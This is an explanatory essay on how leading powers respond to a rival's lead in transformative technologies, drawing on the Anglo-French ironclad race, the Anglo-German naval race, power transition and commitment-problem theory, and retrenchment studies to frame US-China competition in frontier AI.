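# Whether leading powers accept a rival's lead in transformative technologies

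## What it means to accept a rival's technological lead

Great powers compete over technology as well as territory, and sometimes the strongest falls behind. A rival builds a better warship, a longer-range missile or a more capable computer program that looks able to shift wealth or military power from one state to the other. Scholars disagree about what usually happens next. Some expect the stronger state to use force before the rival overtakes it. Others expect it to give up the contest to limit its losses, and a third group doubts that being first with an invention matters as much as governments suppose. The question matters now because the United States leads China in frontier AI (the most capable AI systems at a given time) and China is trying to close the gap. Either government may have to decide whether it can accept the other's lead.

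Losing the lead in one technology is different from losing first place in the world. In 1860 France had the most advanced warship afloat, but Britain was still by far the stronger naval and industrial power. A state can also keep making the best discoveries while a rival that has a bigger economy, or is better at applying discoveries, passes it in output and military strength. Most historical research on rising and declining powers is about changes of first place, so it bears only indirectly on the AI question, which at least begins as a question about one technology.

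### Powers, leads and transitions

The leading power is the state with the greatest overall economic and military capability in its international system. *Past Eras of Great Power Competition* (Lynch and Hoffman, 2020) compares great powers under political and diplomatic, ideological, informational, military and economic headings. Technology is included under these headings rather than given its own, which is one reason a single advance seldom settles which state ranks first overall. A challenger is a state whose capability is growing fast enough to match or pass the leading power's, and a power transition is the period in which it catches up and overtakes. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider term, "systemic transition", for any dramatic change in how power is distributed among the great powers. Its most recent case is the end of the Cold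 War, when the Soviet Union's collapse left the United States as the only superpower, although neither state had overtaken the other.

A transformative technology is one that can change the distribution of wealth or military power among states. A technological lead is an advantage in inventing, producing or using a technology, and observers can measure it in time (such as months ahead of a rival) or in performance. A state can lead in one of these activities without leading in the others, and this happens more often than talk of "the lead" suggests. A state leads in invention if it makes the technology work first, in production if it can make large quantities at an acceptable price, and in use if its firms, offices and households adopt the technology widely. Military application is a further step, because someone has to turn the technology into weapons and train people to fight with them.

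The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) draws the main distinction between innovation capacity, the ability to produce breakthroughs new to the world, and diffusion capacity, the ability to spread them through the economy. Which one a government should watch depends on its concerns. In testimony to a US congressional commission, the political scientist Ding (2023) granted that measures of innovation may deserve priority where prestige, control of supply chains or military power is at stake, but he wanted more attention to diffusion in other cases.

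The gap between inventing and using is widest for general-purpose technologies, which engineers improve continually and most of the economy ends up using, as happened with electricity. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding puts AI in this class because its uses are so varied and wide-ranging. If AI behaves like electricity, its benefits will arrive gradually and go to whoever uses it most widely. Others expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. A country where AGI arrived abruptly might gain a decisive strategic advantage, large and lasting enough to impose its will on all others. A leading power that expects AI to spread like electricity therefore has much less reason to panic over a rival's better model than one that expects AGI to arrive abruptly.

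### Responses, from neglect to attack

The table lists the ways a leading power can respond when it finds a rival ahead, ordered roughly by how far each departs from business as usual.

| Response | What the leading power does | Effect on the rival's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Carries on as before | None |
| Copying | Builds its own version | Narrows it by effort at home |
| Outspending | Commits more money, plant and people than the rival can match | Narrows or reverses it by effort at home |
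| Denial | Keeps the technology or its inputs from the rival, for example by export controls | Slows the rival down |
| Bargaining for parity | Offers limits on itself in return for limits on the rival | Replaces the lead with agreed equality |
| Retrenchment | Cuts commitments and costs in response to relative decline | None directly |
| Sabotage | Damages the rival's programme covertly, short of open war | Sets the rival back by force |
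| Attack | Goes to war over the lead or what it portends | Destroys the lead, if the war succeeds |

Bargaining and retrenchment are peaceful, so hostility does not rise steadily down the table. They come after denial only because the leading power has to give up something it already holds. In bargaining it gives up its superiority, and in retrenchment it gives up bases or commitments.

Retrenchment is also easy to mistake for giving in. Parham (2024), following the political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent, defines it as a deliberate cut in the total cost of a state's foreign policy, and adds that a great power may pull back its forces to concentrate on innovation, which is a way of catching up. Retrenching states usually shift burdens to allies, cut military spending and personnel, and stay out of militarised disputes, according to International Security's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*.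 An observer cannot tell from any of these actions what the state intends to do about the technology. Accommodation goes further, because the state grants the challenger status, influence or territory to avoid a conflict.

Of the kinds of attack at the bottom of the table, the most relevant here is preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. In a pre-emptive attack, a state strikes because it believes its enemy is about to attack. A government that bombed a rival's data centres for fear of what they might produce in five years would be waging preventive war, even if it called the attack something else.

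Acceptance is a leading power's decision to live with a rival's lead without trying to reverse it by force or denial. It depends on how the government treats the rival, so it rules out denial, sabotage and attack. It allows copying and outspending, because a state that builds its own version still tolerates the rival's having one. A government that spends heavily to regain first place does not intend to stay second, however, so duration has to be part of any claim about acceptance. Living with a rival's lead for three years while catching up is a much smaller concession than living with it permanently. A government that ignores the lead has accepted it only if it knows about the lead.

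Acceptance can be willing, negotiated, or resigned. A leading power accepts willingly when it could resist but judges that resistance isn't worth the trouble. Under negotiated parity, it agrees to give up its own superiority, though it is then accepting an equal rather than a superior. A resigned government has tried to stop the rival, failed, and given up. These may look identical from outside, since in each case the rival has the technology and there is no fighting, but they probably differ in how long they last. A resigned government still wants its old position back and may try again when it sees an opening, whereas a willing one would first have to change its mind about the danger.

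### Britain and the French ironclads

France laid down La Gloire, the first armoured warship built for the open sea, in March 1858 and launched her in November 1859. She was a steam frigate with a wooden hull under iron plates about four and a half inches thick. According to Breemer (2011), in *The Great Race*, navies had known steam, iron and explosive shells for years, and the French achievement was to combine steam power, armour and shell-firing guns in one large ship. Britain was far ahead in production, with more than four times France's output of pig iron. It also led in civilian use. Iron-hulled, propeller-driven merchant ships were common by mid-century, according to Brownlee (1987), in *H.M.S. Warrior*, while the Admiralty had ordered only a few small experimental ones. France's lead was in military application, and Britain remained the leading power throughout.

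Lambert's *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, which draws on ministers' letters and Admiralty files, finds that Britain deliberately let France go first with the ironclad frigate. Britain had its own design by March 1858, but it waited because it expected to out-build France whenever it had to. The Admiralty's stated reasoning supports Lambert. Breemer quotes its golden rule, "to follow and overtake rather than to initiate", and Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for warship design, explained in 1858 that a state with so large a fleet had no interest in introducing a costly new type of ship until a foreign power forced it to. Once France had done so, he wanted to answer without delay. Brownlee, by contrast, comes close to saying that the Royal Navy was simply complacent, with admirals who trusted in numbers and made the minimum response to each French move.

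Britain responded to the French ironclad La Gloire with HMS Warrior, ordered in May 1859 and launched in December 1860. Measured by launch date, France led by thirteen months. The lead is harder to judge by performance. Warrior was faster, had an iron hull and displaced over 9,000 tons to La Gloire's roughly 5,600. But La Gloire's armour ran from end to end, while Warrior's covered 56 per cent of her hull, and some British officers thought her a poor reply to a threat just across the Channel. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, called her "a fine yacht, but not an efficient Ship of War" in a letter reproduced in Fuller's *Seagoing purposes indispensable to the defence of this country*.

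Brownlee credits Warrior with deterring the French emperor, Napoleon III, from a naval contest, but this claim fits poorly with the dates. France laid down ten more ironclads in 1861, after Warrior was afloat, and in February of that year the naval members of the Admiralty board feared that the French might command the Channel by the following spring. In the yearly count in StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870*, France led by five ironclads in commission to four in 1862, the two were level in 1863, and Britain led by eleven to five in 1864. Britain closed the gap by outspending France. From the spring of 1861 it converted five unfinished wooden battleships and ordered four very large iron frigates, and Lambert dates its recovery of undisputed superiority to 1864.

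Britain could have responded in other ways. Brownlee remarks that British yards would build ironclads for any nation except France. This was a form of denial, but it was little use against the country that had built the first ironclad. William Gladstone, the chancellor of the exchequer, and the radical politician Richard Cobden pressed for a treaty limiting both navies, but Palmerston replied that it would "shackle the free action and discretion of England". He also dismissed a scheme, discussed in Parliament in July 1861, that would have given Britain twice as many ironclads as France, saying that the emperor would laugh. British strategy included an assault on the French naval base at Cherbourg, but only after a war had begun. Lambert judges that neither country stood to gain from a war.

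Britain willingly accepted a French lead for about three years, believing it could end that lead when it chose. It refused negotiated limits and never accepted lasting inferiority. France eventually resigned itself to falling behind, because it could not keep up the expense of using its ships to push Britain into supporting its plans for Europe. In December 1861 Napoleon III's government gave up its practice of raising extra money without consulting the legislature, and the naval programme ran down.

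Britain could be patient because it had two advantages that a leading power will not always have. Its industrial base was big enough to make catching up nearly certain, and it had good information about what the French were building. The French wanted their fleet to impress, so they made no attempt to hide their efforts, and London had detailed drawings of the new ships. A government that doubted it could ever catch up, or could not tell how far ahead its rival was, would have had a harder choice.

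The three main views disagree over how leading powers decide whether to accept a rival's lead. The view closest to power transition theory holds that a leading power fights to avoid being passed, so denial, sabotage and the risk of preventive war should all grow as the challenger draws near. A second view predicts that the leading power will give way once resistance becomes too great a burden. *Graceful Decline* (MacDonald and Parent 2011) compared eighteen cases of acute relative decline since 1870 and found that great powers often retrenched, and often successfully. It explains how far a state pulls back by how fast it is declining. Third, Ding argues that spreading a general-purpose technology matters more than inventing it, whereas a standard explanation emphasises monopolising innovation. Ding's view predicts changes in the balance of power better than it predicts how leading powers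 behave. A rival's lead in invention should change that balance slowly, if at all, until the rival's economy adopts the technology widely. A leading power that understood this could safely tolerate such a lead, though it might still panic.

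## The case that leading powers fight to avoid being overtaken

Unlike Britain in the ironclad race, a leading power that expects to keep getting weaker must either fight now, while its chances are good, or come to terms later with a stronger rival. The worse those terms look, the more sense it makes to fight now. The Greek historian Thucydides attributed the war that broke out between Sparta and Athens in 431 BC to Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. A. J. P. Taylor, in his history of European diplomacy from 1848 to 1918, thought that every war between great powers in those years had started as a preventive war.

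The leading power may also have more to lose from dropping a rank than other states do. Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* says that it hardly matters to Germany whether its economy is the third largest or the fifth, whereas the strongest state gets to set the rules for everyone else. If so, a state should do more to avoid falling from first to second than from third to fourth, and it may even think this worth fighting a war.

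### Who attacks whom

The theorists usually cited for this view disagree about who starts the war. The American political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who set out power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958), argued that the dominant state builds an international order that suits it, and that industrial growth then lifts another state towards its level. A newcomer that is content with this order has no reason to fight, but if it is dissatisfied, war becomes likely as the two states approach equality, because the newcomer then has a fair chance of winning. Organski expected the challenger to start the war, and to do so before it had overtaken the leader. After studying more cases with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980), he concluded that the challenger attacks after overtaking. Later members of the school held that the danger begins when the challenger has 80 per cent of the leader's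 power, and in 2000 they reported that war becomes more likely before the overtaking and less likely after it. Jack Levy reviews this history in a book symposium, *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), and concludes that the question of timing is still open.

Taken literally, the best-known theory in this family predicts that challengers attack leading powers. Levy thinks this leaves a gap in the theory. A challenger that attacks while it is still weaker will probably lose, and would do better to follow the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping's advice and bide its time. The leading power can see that too, which gives it a reason to strike first. Organski mentioned this possibility briefly, but neither he nor his followers developed it much. Ronald Tammen and others in the school argued that a dominant state would hold back from preventive war because it would be breaking its own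 rules and might split its alliance. Levy doubts that any government would give such worries high priority. He suspects that in a war against an established nuclear power, the material losses would matter far more than the diplomatic ones.

Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) argues that a dominant state's costs tend to rise as it pays for the armies, alliances and subsidies that hold its order together. Meanwhile, the techniques that made it rich spread to other countries, and eventually its power no longer matches its position. Gilpin called the war that then decides who will run the system a hegemonic war. He thought either side might start it, but he described destroying the challenger, while the dominant state still has the military advantage, as the first and most attractive response to decline, ahead of raising more money or giving up commitments. Levy admires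 the book's history and theory but notes that it never led to a sustained programme of testing.

Dale Copeland went furthest in blaming the leader. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), he argued that dominant military powers start major wars when they believe that their decline will be deep and that they cannot stop it, while rising states should prefer to wait. A declining state that faces several other great powers will attack only if it is clearly stronger than each of them, since it may have to fight more than one. If it has only one rival, it may attack even if the two are equally strong. Copeland's main case is Germany in 1914, which had the best army in Europe and feared the growth of Russia. However, he ranks states by military strength. If economy, navy and empire count as well, Britain still ranked above Germany in 1914, so his strongest example is a state that led on land in Europe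 but was itself a challenger at sea.

None of these theories requires leaders to act irrationally, but the possibility that they might strengthens the view. Steve Chan, the political scientist whose book on the subject the symposium reviews, argues that a shift in power can lead to war by provoking envy, anger and resentment. He also draws on prospect theory, the finding in psychology that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Levy considers this a plausible explanation for why leaders of declining states sometimes gamble.

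### Why the two sides cannot simply make a deal

Because war is destructive, both sides could do better by agreeing beforehand to something close to the split of the spoils it would produce. A theory of preventive war therefore has to explain why they don't. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gave the standard answer, which is a commitment problem. The rising state will later have both the power and the incentive to break whatever bargain it makes today.

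In a simple model of this, two states contest a prize that yields 1 unit of benefit in every period. Both value a benefit next period at a fraction d of the same benefit now, so the whole stream is worth V = 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d). The declining state wins with probability p if they fight today, but with a lower probability q if they fight in any later period. The winner keeps the prize permanently, and war reduces the declining state's payoff by c.

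Fighting today is therefore worth pV − c to the declining state. The value of waiting has two parts. Today the rising state can buy peace by handing over, at most, the whole of this period's prize, which is worth 1. Tomorrow it will be stronger, and it will offer only just enough to prevent a war on the new odds, which is qV − c. It cannot take more than the entire prize, so this second part never falls below zero. The declining state fights if

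pV − c > 1 + d·max(0, qV − c).

With d = 0.9, and so V = 10, and with p = 0.7, three cases come out as follows.

| Chance of winning tomorrow (q) | Cost of war (c) | Value of fighting today | Most that waiting can be worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 5 | 1.9 | War |
| 0.65 | 2 | 5 | 5.05 | Peace |
| 0.3 | 8 | −1 | 1 | Peace |

If the declining state's chances of winning fall from 70 per cent to 30 and the cost of war is fairly low, waiting isn't worthwhile even if the rival concedes everything today. If its chances fall only to 65 per cent, a generous offer today is just enough to cover the loss. If war costs 8, the state stays at peace even when its chances fall to 30 per cent, because fighting is worse than ending up with nothing. With a fall that large, the cost must exceed 6, or 60 per cent of the prize's total value, to prevent war. A rival able to retaliate with nuclear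 weapons can raise the cost that far.

Fearon concludes that a declining state may fight because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it does not expect its rival to attack. He thinks the United States fought the Gulf War of 1991 for this reason. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to bargain very hard. In Fearon's model, both sides know each other's motives and strength exactly, so the problem does not come from misjudging the rival. The rising state has no special appetite for conquest, but it will use whatever extra leverage it gains, so reassurances about its intentions do not help.

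Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned this into a general condition. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the losses the two sides avoid by keeping the peace. Suppose that war would destroy a fifth of the prize and that both states care about the future almost as much as the present. Under Powell's formula, war is then certain if the shift exceeds 25 percentage points. If the shift is smaller, a deal is possible because the declining state can concede a little at a time as its position weakens, and each concession leaves it no worse off than a war would.

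A leading power can accept a much larger decline without fighting if it expects its rival to bargain less hard. The rule used for the table gives the rising state everything saved by avoiding a later war. Powell instead considers the most the rising state could credibly leave the declining state. The rising state would accept anything better than its own payoff from war, so it could leave the declining state qV plus the rising state's cost of fighting. If that cost is also 2, waiting in the first case is worth 5.5 to the declining state rather than 1.9, and there is no war. War follows once q drops below about 0.64 under the table's rule, but only once it drops below about 0.24 under Powell's.

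The model assumes a single shift in power whose size and date both governments know, but real governments have to guess them. A government that sees some chance of recovering its position should estimate a higher q, which makes waiting more attractive. One that exaggerates its own decline may start an unnecessary war. Fearon adds that a rising state may want to give up or limit the source of its new strength to avoid an attack, if it can do so reliably. A verifiable limit on the number of warships should therefore reassure a rival more than a promise to behave well, which doesn't change q.

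### Allison's sixteen cases

The political scientist Graham Allison popularized the argument in *Destined for War* (2017), a book about the United States and China. He calls the danger Thucydides's Trap. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from his project at Harvard, lists sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The four peaceful cases are Spain's rise against Portugal in the 1490s, the rise of the United States against Britain around 1900, the Soviet Union's challenge to the United States in the Cold War, and Germany's rise against Britain and France since 1990.

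These figures depend heavily on historians' judgement. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the researchers searched standard histories for competition between major rising and ruling powers, then checked each case against specialist accounts. A state could count as ruling in one region or in one domain, such as command of the sea. A war counts if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. Of the 95 wars between states since 1816 in a widely used dataset, only six met the project's criteria.

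Hanania (2021) objects that the definitions are unclear, that the analysis omits other causes of war, and that the selection of cases is biased. The first objection is hard to dismiss, since the Belfer Center itself acknowledges that scholars have no agreed measure of national power. The selection problem comes from using general histories to find cases. Historians write much more about rivalries that ended in war than about states that quietly drew level with one another, so this kind of search will probably miss peaceful cases. Allison replies that he tried to include every case rather than take a sample, and that a complete list cannot suffer from the usual kind of selection bias. This reply depends on the list being complete, and the project is still looking for more cases, including regional contests and lesser powers.

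Critics also dispute the coding, and some of their corrections raise the war rate while others lower it. Defense One rejects the case of Germany against Britain and France, because all three relied on the United States, a much stronger state that wanted the change to go smoothly. Removing that case would leave twelve wars in fifteen cases, or 80 per cent. Lynch and Hoffman report a count by the military historian James Lacey, who found that only two of fifteen great rivalries passed without a direct major clash, the Cold War and Britain's accommodation of the United States. By contrast, Chan regards the peaceful Anglo-American case as the only clear power transition in history. Because the war rate can range from 80 per cent to zero depending on how a transition is defined, it is of little use for forecasting.

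Other features of the cases fit the outcomes equally well. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* sorts the same sixteen cases by whether alliances were involved. Nine of the ten cases with alliances ended in war, as did three of the six without. Predicting war only when alliances were involved would therefore be right in twelve of the sixteen cases, the same number as predicting war every time. Chan (2018), in *More Than One Trap*, objects more broadly that the popular argument concentrates on one explanation of war and neglects others that Thucydides himself discussed.

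Allison anticipated some of this criticism. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, notes that *Destined for War* has an appendix called "Seven Straw Men". Under the fifth straw man, Allison grants that he has too few cases to establish statistical laws and says that he wanted to explore a phenomenon. He also denies that war is inevitable, which is why the peaceful cases matter to him. But the book still relies heavily on the proportion of cases that ended in war. *War with China* points out that Allison repeats it constantly to support his claim that war is likelier than most people admit.

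A more basic limitation of the figures is that Allison counts wars regardless of who began them. In the first war in the file, France, the ruling power, got its allies to invade Habsburg lands in 1521. In the next two, the rising power attacked. The Ottoman sultan Suleiman attacked Hungary in 1526 and besieged Vienna three years later, and Sweden's king, Gustavus Adolphus, landed an army in Germany in 1630. Among the later wars, France declared war on Prussia in 1870, though under heavy provocation, while Japan, the rising power both times, attacked Russia in 1904 and the United States in 1941. The twelve wars suggest that transitions are dangerous, but they do not show that the leading power is usually the attacker.

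### What statistical tests found

Organski and Kugler ran the first serious test in *The War Ledger*, using the strongest states from 1860 to 1975. They found major wars only where one state had drawn level with another and was overtaking it, and even then war came only about half the time. Levy says overtaking is not necessary for a great-power war, since Chan lists numerous such wars that happened without any transition. He adds that the pattern could still hold as a strong statistical tendency.

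Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama re-analysed the data in 1988 and found that overtakings raised the risk of war among great powers in general, including pairs in which neither state was dominant. This supports the idea that shifts in power are dangerous, but weakens the idea that they are especially dangerous when the leading state is overtaken. Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino were more sceptical in *Lost in Transition* (2009), concluding that transitions between leading powers are very rare and have more often resulted from wars than caused them.

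The tests also tend to leave out the challenger's satisfaction with the existing order, which Organski thought essential. Researchers have tried to measure it by how closely two states' alliances match, or by what a government pays to borrow, but DiCicco and colleagues report substantial objections to each attempt and no consensus. Without a good measure, the theory is difficult to refute, because when an overtaking is peaceful, as the Anglo-American one was, the theory's defenders can say that the challenger must have been satisfied. Hardly anyone has systematically tested which side starts wars during transitions. Levy calls this a basic descriptive question that neither camp has given nearly enough attention.

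### The Anglo-German naval race

A single rivalry cannot settle a statistical question, but it can show whether a leading power under pressure reasoned as the theory predicts. Germany passed navy laws in 1898 and 1900 that committed it to a large battle fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted a fleet smaller than Britain's but strong enough that Britain, even if it won, would lose too many ships to face its other rivals. He took seriously the possibility of a preventive British attack during a "danger zone" of some years, when the fleet would be large enough to alarm the British but too small to resist them.

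Britain then made Germany's challenge easier, at least for a while. In 1906 it launched HMS Dreadnought, which was faster than earlier battleships and carried ten heavy guns instead of four. Half a century earlier, the Admiralty had preferred to let others introduce costly new types of ship. This time the First Sea Lord, Sir John Fisher, chose to go first, partly because Japan and the United States were already working on similar ships. Dreadnought made every older battleship second-rate, and Britain had by far the most of them. Germany had to enlarge its docks and widen the Kiel Canal for ships of the new size, but it now had far fewer ships to catch up with in the class that mattered. It began building its own dreadnoughts in 1907, and a 1908 law raised the rate to four a year.

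British ministers came closest to expecting to be overtaken in the winter of 1908–09. The Admiralty had reports that German yards were ordering guns and armour ahead of schedule, and it feared that Germany could match or even overtake Britain in dreadnoughts by 1912. It asked for six new battleships. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, who wanted the money for social reform, argued for four. The press and the Conservative opposition campaigned for eight. The government agreed to order four at once and four more if German building required them, and it eventually built all eight. The secret German acceleration turned out not to exist, but for several months the cabinet had believed that Britain's lead was in real danger, and ministers debated how many ships to order.

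Some people did propose a strike. Fisher suggested to King Edward VII more than once that the navy should "Copenhagen" the German fleet, meaning seize or destroy it without warning, as Britain had done to Denmark's in 1807. The king told him he must be mad, and no British cabinet adopted the idea. In 1905 a junior Admiralty minister, Arthur Lee, said publicly that in a war the Royal Navy would strike before the other side had read of the declaration in the newspapers. Jonathan Steinberg, in *The Copenhagen Complex* (1966), traced how such remarks fed a lasting German fear of surprise attack.

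In February 1912 the British government sent Lord Haldane, the war secretary, to Berlin to bargain with the Kaiser, Tirpitz and the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. Britain wanted Germany to slow its naval building, and in return Germany wanted a promise that Britain would stay neutral if Germany was at war on the continent. The British would promise only not to make or join an unprovoked attack on Germany, and Germany went ahead with a new navy law that added ships and kept more of the fleet ready for action. The talks failed over something close to Powell's commitment problem, in which a concession changes the balance of power and so invites further demands. If Britain had stayed neutral while Germany defeated France, Germany might have gained the resources of western Europe and could have used them to build a much larger fleet.

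Churchill, by then in charge of the Admiralty, announced in March 1912 that Britain would keep a 60 per cent superiority in dreadnoughts over Germany's existing programme and would lay down two ships for every one Germany added to that programme. Britain also brought battleships home from the Mediterranean, where it increasingly relied on France. Naval spending rose by more than half between 1908 and 1914, but Parliament could raise income tax to pay for it. The German government had few direct taxes of its own, and from 1912 it gave priority to the army. When war began in August 1914, Britain had about twenty dreadnought battleships in service and Germany had thirteen.

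The naval race is mostly evidence against the view that leading powers fight to avoid being overtaken. Britain had the stronger fleet throughout and a head of the navy who was willing to attack, but it chose to outbuild Germany instead. The commitment model explains this fairly well. British yards and revenues kept q close to p, and c was very high because attacking the German fleet would probably have led to a war in France against a German army that Britain could not stop. Powell describes a separate route to war, in which a state fights because deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat. Britain found the race expensive but could afford to continue. A defender of the view can fairly say that Britain never faced the conditions under which the theory predicts an attack, since apart from those few months in 1909 it did not really expect to lose its lead.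 We can therefore learn little from this case about a leading power that knows it cannot catch up.

Allison's file nevertheless counts Britain and Germany among the twelve wars. But Britain entered the war after Germany had invaded Belgium, two years after the naval race had in effect been decided. Germany was the country with a preventive motive in 1914, and its concern was Russia. German leaders saw Russian military power growing fast and, Fearon argues, feared what a stronger Russia would demand in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Even if Russia had wished to promise restraint, nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia had the upper hand. This is the best evidence for Copeland's version of the view. However, the Germans seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down, so Fearon thinks that fear of the future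 made them readier to risk a war but was not enough on its own to make them start one.

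## The case that leading powers give way when resistance costs too much

A second group of scholars thinks that most declining powers are more careful than Germany was in 1914. A declining state has less to spend on its forces and allies, and a war would use up much of what remains. It can instead cut its commitments until it can afford them again, and let a stronger rival have whatever would cost too much to keep. In their brief for International Security, MacDonald and Parent attribute this caution to competition. Governments have good reason to moderate their ambitions because more disciplined rivals take advantage of states that get bogged down in costly conflicts or pretend to be stronger than they are.

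### How often declining powers retrench

MacDonald and Parent consider a great power to be in acute relative decline if it drops at least one place in the ranking by share of world output and stays there for at least five years. In their 2011 article, the declining state retrenched in eleven to fifteen of the eighteen cases, or 61 to 83 per cent. The range presumably reflects cases that are hard to classify. Over five years, declining states raised military spending by 2.2 per cent, against 8.4 per cent for other great powers. They cut their forces by 0.8 per cent, while the others added 2.1 per cent. They were about a quarter less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state.

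War broke out near the change of rank in one to four of the eighteen cases, far less often than in Allison's list. Much of the difference arises because MacDonald and Parent include any great power that drops in rank, even from fourth to fifth.

Six of the fifteen states that may have retrenched later regained their old rank, and none of the other three states did. MacDonald and Parent take this as evidence that retrenchment works, but three states make a small comparison group. If the six recoveries had fallen at random among the eighteen states, all six would have been among the fifteen about 27 per cent of the time. The figures do show that retrenchment is compatible with recovery, which matters because critics predict that it will invite attack and demoralise allies.

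In their 2018 book, *Twilight of the Titans*, MacDonald and Parent cut the list to sixteen cases and measured how deep each decline was. *衰落大国战略收缩的机理* (Ma, 2020), a Chinese review of the book, gives the thresholds. A decline is shallow if the state's share of all the great powers' output falls by less than two percentage points in the five years after it loses its place, moderate if the share falls by two to four, and deep if it falls by more. MacDonald and Parent expect a state in shallow decline to economise mainly at home, for instance by holding down military spending, and a state in deep decline to shed commitments abroad as well.

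They also identify four conditions that make retrenchment easier: local allies can take over the burden, giving up one commitment does not endanger the others, defenders have the advantage over attackers, and the state ranks low enough to fear dropping out of the great powers altogether. Where at most two conditions held, 44 to 67 per cent of declining states retrenched. Where three or four held, all of them did. With sixteen cases, those percentages must mean four to six of nine states in the first group and all seven in the second, or eleven to thirteen retrenchments in all. *The Dynamics of US Retrenchment in the Middle East* (MacDonald and Parent, 2024) applies the four conditions to American policy.

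The condition about rank makes the strongest state less likely to retrench, because it has reserves to draw on and can put off the decision. MacDonald and Parent therefore expect the United States to retrench slowly. They support its reduction of forces in the Middle East, from more than 250,000 troops at the height of the war on terrorism to about a tenth of that by 2024, partly because it can then concentrate on China. A government that retrenches for this reason is preparing to resist its main rival, so the rates of retrenchment do not measure how often leading powers accept a rival's lead.

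Measuring decline by output alone can also miss declines that alarmed governments at the time. Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, points out that the list includes no American or Chinese declines, although tens of millions of Chinese starved during the Great Leap Forward of 1958–62, Mao Zedong's failed drive to industrialise. China became more aggressive in those years, completing its break with the Soviet Union and attacking India, but after the upheaval of the Cultural Revolution it sought better relations with the United States. Zelikow would prefer a list of the occasions when great powers seriously debated their own decline, including the years from 1949 to 1954, when Americans considered preventive war against the Soviet Union. He still expects such a list to support MacDonald and Parent's main argument.

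The results may also depend heavily on Britain, which is the declining state in six of the sixteen cases, as Defense One notes, and may have been unusually good at managing decline. Ma objects that only three cases fall after 1945. In two of those, Britain in 1946 and the Soviet Union in 1987, the declining state was highly belligerent, though neither started a preventive war. Ma also thinks the book better explains how states retrench than why they retrench instead of fighting.

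Even successful retrenchment can make war more likely later. After Japan defeated it in 1905, Russia scaled back its ambitions in East Asia, settled its old rivalry with Britain and strengthened its alliance with France. Its national income recovered to 97 per cent of Britain's. Zelikow argues that Russian leaders, who had backed down in one Balkan crisis after another, then felt able to stand firm in the next. Russia's recovery also made Germany fearful in 1914.

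### Britain's concessions to the United States

Few of these cases involve the top-ranked state, so Britain's concessions to the United States are especially important. The American economy overtook Britain's in the early 1870s, but Britain kept a much bigger navy for decades afterwards and could still have fought when it made its early concessions.

The first crisis concerned the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. In July 1895 the American secretary of state, Richard Olney, demanded that Britain submit the dispute to arbitration. He appealed to the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy since 1823 of opposing new European colonies in the Americas. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, replied that the doctrine had no standing in international law. President Grover Cleveland then told Congress that the United States would decide where the border ran and resist any British attempt to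 take land beyond it.

Britain had overwhelming superiority at sea, but most of its fleet had to watch France and Russia, and Canada was very hard to defend. In January 1896 the Kaiser added to its worries by publicly congratulating the president of the Transvaal, in southern Africa, on defeating a British-led raid. The cabinet overruled Salisbury and agreed to negotiate. Britain conceded that the United States had a say in the borders of a British colony. In return it got a rule that fifty years' possession gave good title to land, and in 1899 the arbitrators awarded Britain about nine-tenths of the disputed territory.

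The next concession had more military importance. In 1850 Britain and the United States had agreed that neither would control or fortify a canal across Central America. The United States now wanted a canal of its own so that it could move warships quickly between the Atlantic and the Pacific. Britain first agreed to an American canal without fortifications, but the Senate insisted on changes. The Hay–Pauncefote Treaty of November 1901 let the United States build and control the canal, and omitted the ban on fortifying it. In return, the United States promised that ships of all nations could use the canal on equal terms. Congress broke this promise in 1912 by exempting American coastal shipping from tolls, but repealed the exemption two years later after British protests.

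Lord Selborne, who headed the Admiralty, wrote privately in 1901 that the Americans could easily afford a navy as large as Britain's, and then a larger one. He wanted to avoid a quarrel with them if possible. Over the next few years Britain ran down its naval bases at Halifax, Esquimalt and Jamaica and brought ships home to European waters.

Canada bore most of the loss when Britain gave way to the United States over the Alaska boundary in 1903. Gold discoveries in the Klondike had made the coastal boundary between Alaska and Canada important, and President Theodore Roosevelt sent troops to the area and made clear that he would impose the American line if necessary. Britain and the United States referred the dispute to a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and the Lord Chief Justice of England, Lord Alverstone. Alverstone voted with the Americans on the main points, which cut Canada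 off from the inlets it wanted, and the Canadian members refused to sign the decision. Canada kept two small islands, and Britain settled its last serious territorial dispute with the United States.

The First World War left Britain in a much weaker position. It owed the American government more than four billion dollars, while American yards were building the sixteen battleships and battlecruisers that Congress had approved in 1916. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Britain accepted equality with the United States in these capital ships. The treaty limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. It also stopped new construction for ten years, with a few exceptions.

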